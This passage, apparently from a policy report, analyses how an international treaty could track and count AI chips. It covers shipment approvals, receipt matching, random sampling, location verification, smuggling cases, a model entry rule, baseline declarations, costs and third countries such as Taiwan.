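2. The technical body checks that the destination is a declared site and that the receiving state has room under its limit. It then approves the shipment and decides whether to send inspectors.
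3. The sender's staff scan every module's identifier into a list, pack the modules and close the crates with numbered seals. The technical body gets a copy of the list before the crates leave.
4. At dispatch, the modules' location changes to "in transit". They stay on the sender's account.
5. Within 48 hours of delivery, the receiver checks the seals, opens the crates and scans the modules.
6. The technical body compares the two lists and moves the matching modules to the receiver's account.
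7. If no receipt has arrived ten days after dispatch, both states and the inspectors get an alert, and the carrier has to show where the crates are.

An intact seal suggests nobody has opened a crate since it was sealed. It doesn't show that the right modules were inside, so an inspector should sometimes watch the packing.

The ten-day alarm assumes air freight. START's 30-day limit would be far too long for chips, because with 100,000 new modules a month making three trips each, up to 300,000 could be in transit before any was late. Heavy racks that travel by sea would need a longer limit than ten days, which the technical body could set when it approves the route.

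Requiring approval is stricter than the IAEA's approach, and it could slow a very busy trade. If those 100,000 modules were shipped in consignments of 1,000, they would need 300 approvals a month. The draft presumes approval for sales and transfers between member states, so most decisions should be routine. The technical body could also approve a regular route between two declared sites for several months at a time, but still require a notice and a list of identifiers for each consignment.

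The draft has an exception for emergency transfers, such as moving chips out of a data centre threatened by a flood. The owner would report the move as soon as practicable, and the technical body would verify it afterwards. Inspectors should visit the new site quickly, because an owner could use an emergency as a pretext for moving chips unobserved.

### Comparing the lists

Suppose A's list has 1,000 identifiers and B finds 994 modules in the crates. A count shows that six are missing, but comparing the identifiers reveals a bigger problem.

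| Result of the comparison | Modules | What happens to them |
|---|---|---|
| On A's list and in the crates | 990 | They move to B's account |
| On A's list but not in the crates | 10 | They stay on A's account while A looks for them |
| In the crates but not on A's list | 4 | They go on B's account while inspectors find out where they came from |

The four extra modules might have been packed by mistake, in which case they belong to another consignment and four of the missing ones are probably in that consignment. They might also be broken modules that someone added to make the crates look fuller.

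The technical body can check the two lists against records from other companies. Avellar and Grunewald describe how auditors could compare an American export licence with the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill or bill of lading (the documents that travel with the goods), and the warehouse's receiving records. Anyone hiding a diversion would have to make all these records agree. Avellar and Grunewald nevertheless rate document checks as low in effectiveness, because people can forge documents and hide behind obscure company structures. They expect the checks to work mainly against less sophisticated smugglers.

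Inspectors therefore need to examine some modules themselves. If someone has removed or replaced 50 of the 1,000, inspectors who check 59 at random have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 50, by the same calculation as for good dies hidden among rejects. The exact figure is 95.6 percent, because inspectors would not pick the same module twice.

The inspectors must choose 59 modules from the sender's list and then ask to see them, because a sample taken from the crates could never include a missing module. They also need to read each module's electronic identifier, not just its label. Reading a loose module's identifier requires a test fixture, so the board maker's test station is a convenient place to do it.

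Small thefts are harder to catch in a single consignment. If only five of the 1,000 modules are missing or replaced, inspectors who check 59 have about a 26 percent chance of finding one. They would need to check roughly 450 to raise that chance to 95 percent. But a smuggler who took five modules at a time would need 2,000 consignments to collect 10,000, and inspectors checking 59 modules in each would have about a 95 percent chance of finding a problem within the first ten consignments.

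Sampling works only if the modules are still there when the inspectors arrive. Baker's sketch includes a minimum holding period, which stops owners from destroying old chips before inspectors can check them. A treaty could likewise require the receiver of each consignment to keep it at the declared site for, say, five days. Without such a rule, a company could receive modules in the morning and send them on in the afternoon, before inspectors could get there. A holding period would also make it harder to show the same modules to inspectors at two sites.

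Holding a module for five days at each of three stops would total 15 days, but the added delay would be shorter because some of that time would overlap with the module's normal wait for assembly. The treaty could let each holding period end early once inspectors had taken their sample or decided not to take one.

### Where the records failed in smuggling cases

Recent American prosecutions suggest that the recipient's receipt matters more than the sender's notice. In a Florida case that the US Department of Justice announced in November 2025, prosecutors accused four people of using a front company and false paperwork to send NVIDIA chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Because the alleged deception concerned the destination, a notice from the sender would not have exposed it, but a receipt from a declared site in the stated country might have.

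In a Texas case announced the following month, prosecutors alleged that, before the chips reached the border, people in American warehouses had replaced NVIDIA's labels with those of an apparently fictitious brand, and that the shipping papers described the chips as ordinary computer parts. Under the treaty procedure, the chips would have stayed on the account of the company that last signed for them, and that company would have had to explain why they never arrived anywhere else.

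In the alleged 2026 scheme with the dummy servers, the real machines went on to China after delivery to a recorded buyer. A shipment record that closes on delivery can't show the onward trip. Each onward trip needs its own notice, and a site that has reported no departures should still have everything it received.

Resale also creates a legal problem. Avellar and Grunewald explain that under US law, NVIDIA and the server builders are not responsible for chips after a distributor or reseller sells them on, unless they know that the buyer plans to divert them. Foreign resellers remain liable, but American officials may need a foreign government's help to see their records. Under a treaty, the state that had the chips on its account would have to obtain those records itself.

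Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* quotes Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calling the current arrangement "kind of an honor-based system". Burga says there is really no way to locate a chip once it leaves the port, and that in-person inspections rarely happen.

### Location checks and chips that are switched off

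One response is to make chips report where they are. Avellar and Grunewald report that researchers have built a basic version of the response-time check for the H100, and that NVIDIA is developing its own version, which uses servers NVIDIA runs. NVIDIA calls the software opt-in, and it will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. As of September 2026, the technology was close to practical use, but no general rule required owners to use it.

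The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require location verification on exported advanced AI chips, using techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026, but a committee vote does not bind chipmakers. Avellar and Grunewald's September paper reports no later step and describes the bill as still under consideration. Semiconductor Engineering describes proposed amendments that would let companies use in-person inspections instead.

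Neither the software nor the bill would help much in tracking a chip in a crate. A chip can't respond without power and a network connection, so Avellar and Grunewald conclude that this method would not detect a diversion during transit. At best, it adds a check after delivery. If the register shows that a data centre installed 1,000 modules on June 1 and only 940 have responded by the end of the month, inspectors have 60 identifiers to ask about. The missing responses don't show where those 60 modules are, or even that anything is wrong, since some may be broken or waiting for power.

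A diverted chip might also be detected when it is switched on, but only if the new owner lets it contact a genuine server. Scott Best of the chip technology company Rambus told Semiconductor Engineering that a private data centre could imitate the servers a chip is trying to reach and make it "believe" it was nearby. Authenticating the servers' messages would prevent that, but it would not help if the owner never connected the chip to an outside network.

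Shippers could add a battery-powered tracker to the seal of a crate to report its position. The tracker would show an unexpected detour within hours, long before the overdue alarm. But it follows the crate, not the modules, so a thief could take the modules and send the tracker on to the right address. Building a tracker into every chip would avoid this problem, but Mike Borza of the chip design company Synopsys warns that the radio and network technology would add cost and power use, and that people determined to keep using a chip could easily defeat it.

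Shipping chips locked may be a more promising approach. Infineon, a German chipmaker, puts a cryptographic key into some of its chips at the factory, and a customer can take over a chip's security settings only after going online to get a certificate. An AI module could similarly be locked until the technical body had matched its receipt to the sender's list. A stolen module would then be unable to compute, even if nobody knew where it was.

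Such a lock would have to be very hard to remove, and whoever held the key could withhold it. Burga raises a similar concern that whoever controls geofencing, which disables a chip outside an approved area, might shut chips down unilaterally, and that an outsider might learn to do so too. A lock that opened permanently at first delivery would be less threatening to the buyer. But it would protect the module only on the journey to its first owner, so later resales would still depend on notices, receipts and inspections.

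## Choosing and drafting the entry rule

A treaty can start counting a chip at any of five points. The table compares them, using illustrative figures for the stock each would leave uncounted.

| Entry point | What inspectors can observe | Sites to watch | Trade secrets at risk | Closeness to use | Uncounted stock, in modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good die | Test records and samples, inside a fab | Probably two or three fabs for most AI dies | Chip designs and yields | Still needs memory and packaging | None |
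| Packaged module | A separate object with a readable identifier, inside a plant | About ten TSMC facilities, plus outside packaging firms | Packaging yields and customers' orders | Needs a board, a host computer and power | 600,000 |
| Board | An object whose modules a repair shop can move | Contract manufacturers, mainly in Asia | Customers' orders | Needs a host computer and power | 800,000 |
| Server | A large, heavy machine with a parts list | Many plants, with no complete list | Customers' orders | Needs power and cooling | 1.1 million |
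| Installed server | A running machine at a known address | Hundreds of large data centres and thousands of small ones | Customers' data, sometimes military work | Ready for use | 1.6 million |

The last column multiplies weekly output by the number of weeks between the wafer test and the entry point. It assumes that the industry makes 100,000 modules a week and that good dies take six weeks to become finished modules. The modules then take two weeks to reach a board, three to become part of a server and five to start work in a data centre. If counting starts at the board, eight weeks of output, or 800,000 modules, is always on its way there. The column counts dies as the modules they could become.

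Six weeks is probably too short for the first step. Epoch AI estimates that packaging, assembly and final test take about eight weeks, with a range of six to ten for the packaging lag. Using eight weeks would raise the last four figures to 800,000, 1 million, 1.3 million and 1.8 million. Epoch AI estimates elsewhere that fabs make the dies about 16 weeks before the finished chips ship. If testing takes one to four of those weeks, a module rule could miss 1.2 to 1.5 million.

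The figures for delays after final test are still illustrative, and the last delay, the wait for installation, may have no natural limit. Fortune (2025) reported that the developer Digital Realty applied in 2019 to build a data centre in Santa Clara, California, which was still an empty shell about six years later because the local utility wasn't ready to supply it with electricity. If the average wait for installation rose from 5 weeks to 26, a rule that counts modules at installation would miss 3.9 million of them, even if packaging took eight weeks.

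Actual output is probably higher than 100,000 a week. Epoch AI's estimates for Google's and Amazon's own chips in the first quarter of 2026 add up to about 831,000, or 64,000 a week, without counting NVIDIA's chips. The calculation also covers only the normal flow of goods, so deliberate stockpiles would add to the total.

Even 600,000 modules is six times the upper end of Baker's range for a serious violation. Starting at the board or the server would increase that number without giving inspectors a short list of sites. The die, the module and the installed server each have a clearer advantage, and a treaty can attach different duties to each.

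### How the 2025 draft divides the work

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues already has two layers. Under Article VI, monitors would track new chips from the fabrication of the processor dies and HBM, through testing, packaging and assembly, until the chips are in a declared cluster. If the monitors could not track a plant's output, the plant would have to stop making AI chips until they could. Article V covers chips already in place, through the register of clusters with more capacity than 16 H100s.

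Article V lets people keep small sets of AI chips outside declared facilities, but Article VI tracks every new chip until it reaches a declared cluster. If a university bought four new H100s, it would own them lawfully, but the tracking would have no end point. Neither article would record older chips held in such small sets, because they left the factory before tracking began and the sets are too small for the register.

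The draft also contains a small error. It requires registration for sets above 16 H100s and describes exempt sets as those below 16, so it is unclear how to treat a set of exactly 16, the capacity of two common H100 servers.

Scher and colleagues knew about the loose chips. Their commentary says states should monitor sales of more than one H100's worth of capacity, and a stricter treaty could register every such chip and sale. They decided against registration because they expected few loose chips to remain and thought whistleblowers and other checks could help reveal anyone who gathered them into a new cluster.

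These reasons are less convincing for new chips, because each one would already have a record under Article VI. Keeping that record open after a small sale would add little work. Newer hardware also makes the gap more serious. About 1,130 Rubin modules would fit in a small van, and they equal 10,000 H100s in the draft's unit of computing capacity.

A list of individual modules would also remain useful if the threshold changed. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that the computation needed to train a model of a given capability falls to about a third each year. If that continued, clusters of about five H100s would matter as much after one year as clusters of 16 do now. The draft restricts AI research partly to prevent this, but research controls might fail. If the treaty had listed only large clusters, inspectors would then have to search for the small ones.

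### What other proposals consider feasible

In recent studies, researchers are more confident about tracking new chips than about finding old ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations and six include production tracking, but only three include fab inspections.

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that today's technology is sufficient to track new chips from fabrication to installation, if states also control transfers and halt production at fabs they cannot track. They reason that few enough plants are involved for governments to stop all production if tracking failed. Their judgement does not cover legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Those are probably the hardest parts of a treaty, so sufficient technology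 does not mean that a treaty is ready to sign.

Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable now and a chip registry as near-term, meaning the registry needs engineering work but no fundamental research. Meters inside chips that record how much the chips compute are further away. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them, then another four years before enough chips have them.

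Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work could provide some assurance with little preparation. They say checks built into chips or attached to them will probably be possible to circumvent until research makes substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart also think inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras.

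An entry rule written now should therefore depend on identifiers, factory records and inspectors. It could let chips report on themselves later, but it should work without self-reporting.

### A model rule

The following rule traces chips from the good die, counts them from the packaged module, and permits their use only after declared installation. Its time limits are illustrative.

1. When a die passes its wafer test, the fab reports its identifier to the treaty's technical body. Every later holder reports when the die arrives, leaves, becomes part of a module or fails. Memory makers and their customers do the same for HBM stacks.
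2. A packaged module becomes accountable when it passes final test. It adds one to the number of modules, and it adds the figure registered for its model to the total computing power.
3. An AI processor that works without HBM becomes accountable when it passes its wafer test.
4. A module stays on the account of the state or territory that hosts the packaging plant until a declared site elsewhere signs for it. Modules awaiting delivery have a separate limit.
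5. Nobody may use a module until its operator has reported where it is installed. The technical body then has three days to compare its identifier with the list and object. Manufacturers may run short tests before installation.
6. If a normal step doesn't happen in time, the deadline in the table below applies.
7. An item leaves the accounts for good only when inspectors certify its destruction.

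| Item | Normal next step | If that step doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Good die | It becomes part of a module | After 12 months, it counts as its share of a module |
| Module in assembly | It passes final test | It becomes accountable 90 days after the plant first joins its dies |
| Finished module | Its operator declares it installed | After 120 days, it counts towards the limit on installed modules |

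Like START's 12-month limit for silos, these deadlines stop an owner from avoiding the count by leaving the last step undone. The first deadline would cover die banks. If Huawei had held 2.9 million dies for a year under this rule, the total would have risen by as many as 1.45 million two-die modules.

The third deadline runs from final test rather than server assembly, so it also covers modules that never reach a server. Reaching the deadline would not give the owner permission to switch the module on. An operator still waiting for electricity would lose part of its allowance to idle machines, but could avoid this by delaying the order or selling the modules to someone who has electricity.

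Clause 4 needs a separate limit because most modules are made in Taiwan. If plants there finished 100,000 a week and kept each one for two weeks, Taiwan would always have about 200,000 on its account without using any of them. Under a single limit, Taiwan would need a large allowance for computing power that mostly belonged to others.

### The baseline declaration for older chips

The model rule would miss every chip made before it took effect. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Researchers could trace 15.7 million of these to the companies that owned them, but had identified the facilities for only about 3 million, or 15 percent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the rest and leave around a million unaccounted for.

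New production will not make those chips harmless. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. If the world's stock doubled to 40 million, 100,000 hidden chips would fall from 0.5 to 0.25 percent of it, but they could still do the same amount of computing.

Hidden chips also weaken the checks on how people use declared ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that how well such checks work depends on how much of the total stock of chips they cover.

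Each state should therefore submit a baseline declaration of the modules, good dies and HBM stacks it held on a single date. The declaration should include broken items, goods in transit and stored items, and list each item's model, identifier, owner and location. Inspectors should assign an identifier to any old item that has no readable one. For very small holdings, the state could rely on sellers' records and require registration when the owner next sells a chip or sends it for repair.

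Chip companies should separately report what they made and where they sent it. Suppose their records show that two million modules went to state A:

| State A's account | Modules |
|---|---|
| Delivered, according to the companies | 2,000,000 |
| Minus modules declared in A | 1,850,000 |
| Minus exports that the receiving states confirm | 50,000 |
| Minus verified destruction | 40,000 |
| Unexplained | 60,000 |

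The 60,000 would stay on A's account until A found them or showed where they went. This would give A a reason to search, although it might lose part of its limit because of dishonest resellers.

The commentary on the 2025 draft suggests declaring data centres in stages, with those above 100,000 H100s declared in the first ten days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. Inspectors could then check the largest sites first, but Scher and colleagues warn that staging could give states more chances to hide chips. Using the same reference date for every stage would reduce that risk, since a chip moved from a large site to a small one after that date would still belong on the first list.

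The baseline is the weakest part of the model rule because a declaration could look complete and still leave out a secret reserve. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can fully rule out hidden data centres with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Better records of new chips cannot fix this weakness.

### Following 1,000 wafers

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* describes a module with two dies of about 800 square millimetres each. A wafer has room for roughly 60 dies of that size, so 1,000 wafers hold about 60,000 dies. If 70 percent pass the wafer test, the fab has 42,000 good dies, enough for 21,000 modules.

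If 5 percent of the modules fail during assembly or final test, the remaining 19,950 fill 2,493 servers of eight modules each, with six left over.

| Step | Who reports | What they report | Mismatch that signals trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Fab | 1,000 finished wafers | Machine records show more wafers |
| Wafer test | Fab | 42,000 good dies and 18,000 rejects | The two don't add up to 60,000, or too many rejects pass a second test |
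| Delivery to packaging | Packaging plant and memory maker | 42,000 dies and 168,000 HBM stacks | The plant received fewer dies than the fab sent, or more memory than it declared |
| Final test | Packaging plant | 19,950 passes and 1,050 failures | The two don't add up to 21,000, or a die appears in two modules |
| Destruction | Packaging plant and inspectors | 1,050 modules, with 2,100 dies and 8,400 HBM stacks | Failed modules are missing, or their dies have the wrong identifiers |
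| Server assembly | Server maker | 2,493 servers with 19,944 modules, and six spare modules | A module is missing, or a server contains one that isn't on the list |
| Installation | Data centre operator | 2,493 servers at a declared address | A server hasn't arrived, or one of its modules turns up elsewhere |

The number of accountable modules rises by 19,950 at final test and doesn't change when the servers are built. Once the data centre declares the servers, 19,944 modules count as installed. The other six remain in the server maker's stock and would also count towards the installed limit after 120 days.

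Spare modules should not accumulate. With eight modules in each server, a production run should leave at most seven over. A server maker that reported 300 spares would have enough for 37 more servers and should have to explain why it hadn't built them. It might be keeping some for repairs, but inspectors could check that against its repair records.

Suppose the packaging plant keeps 500 working modules and reports them as failures. It declares 19,450 passes and 1,550 failures, which still add up to 21,000. The fab's and memory maker's figures also match. Inspectors discover the deception when they come to watch the failed modules being destroyed, because the plant has only 1,050 to show them. It could make 500 fakes, but these would need 1,000 dies with the right identifiers.

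Many mismatches will be honest mistakes. If a worker puts a module in the wrong crate, one site will have too few and another too many, and the identifiers will show what happened. A shortage that doesn't match a surplus anywhere else is more worrying, especially if the same company keeps reporting such shortages.

### Cost, secrecy and third countries

A system with this many reports could cost too much to run. Existing export controls are hard to enforce. The US government requested $450 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security for fiscal year 2027, and Avellar and Grunewald think even that would not fully close its resource gap. They conclude that following every exported chip through its whole paper trail would not be feasible, because the trail runs through many small resellers and several legal systems, so they recommend tracing a random sample.

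The model rule would require each holder to report directly to one body, so officials wouldn't have to reconstruct a chip's history from private files. If every module generated ten reports, 100,000 modules a week would produce a million entries a week, which an ordinary database can handle. Even if recording and checking identifiers added $20 to the cost of each module, that would be about 0.3 percent of the $6,400 cost that Epoch AI estimates for a B200.

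Inspectors would cost much more than data entry. The technical body could leave routine checks to accredited private auditors and send its own staff to investigate mismatches and inspect a random sample of sites. Avellar and Grunewald's warning would still apply to older chips and dishonest resellers, so the budget should allow for a long backlog after the baseline declaration.

Protecting commercial secrets is harder. The combined reports could reveal a fab's yield, a chip designer's sales and a cloud company's expansion plans. Ansari argues that perfect privacy and perfect verification are fundamentally in tension, and the model rule does not resolve this.

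The treaty can limit who learns the figures by having inspectors check yields at the fab and by showing each company only its own records. It should also prevent the technical body from passing commercial data to governments. This matters particularly under the 2025 draft, in which the United States and China would initially be the only members of the council that oversees the technical body. TSMC would have good reason to fear that its yields might reach Intel or SMIC. If these protections failed, companies might reasonably ask for compensation.

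The model rule also depends on third countries, above all Taiwan for dies and modules and South Korea for memory. Counting chips only from installation would reduce this dependence, but the United States and China would still need other countries' help to find servers assembled or installed abroad. The 2025 draft would give these countries a reason to join, since it would deny AI chip sales to non-members by default.

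For Taiwan, Scher and colleagues propose an arrangement modeled on the agreement among Taiwan, the United States and the IAEA that lets the IAEA inspect Taiwan's nuclear sites. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but has said it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles. A similar declaration on AI chips would avoid the question of whether Taiwan can sign as a state. China would still have to accept the arrangement, and it might object to giving the United States a special role.

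The treaty should include a fallback in case Taipei refuses to take part or later withdraws. Modules from Taiwan could begin to count when they first arrive at a declared site in a member state, where staff would read and report their identifiers. Dies and modules still in Taiwan would go uncounted, as would anything sent directly to a non-member. Member states would at least have a record of their own imports, and they could return to the full rule once inspectors had access to the plants.
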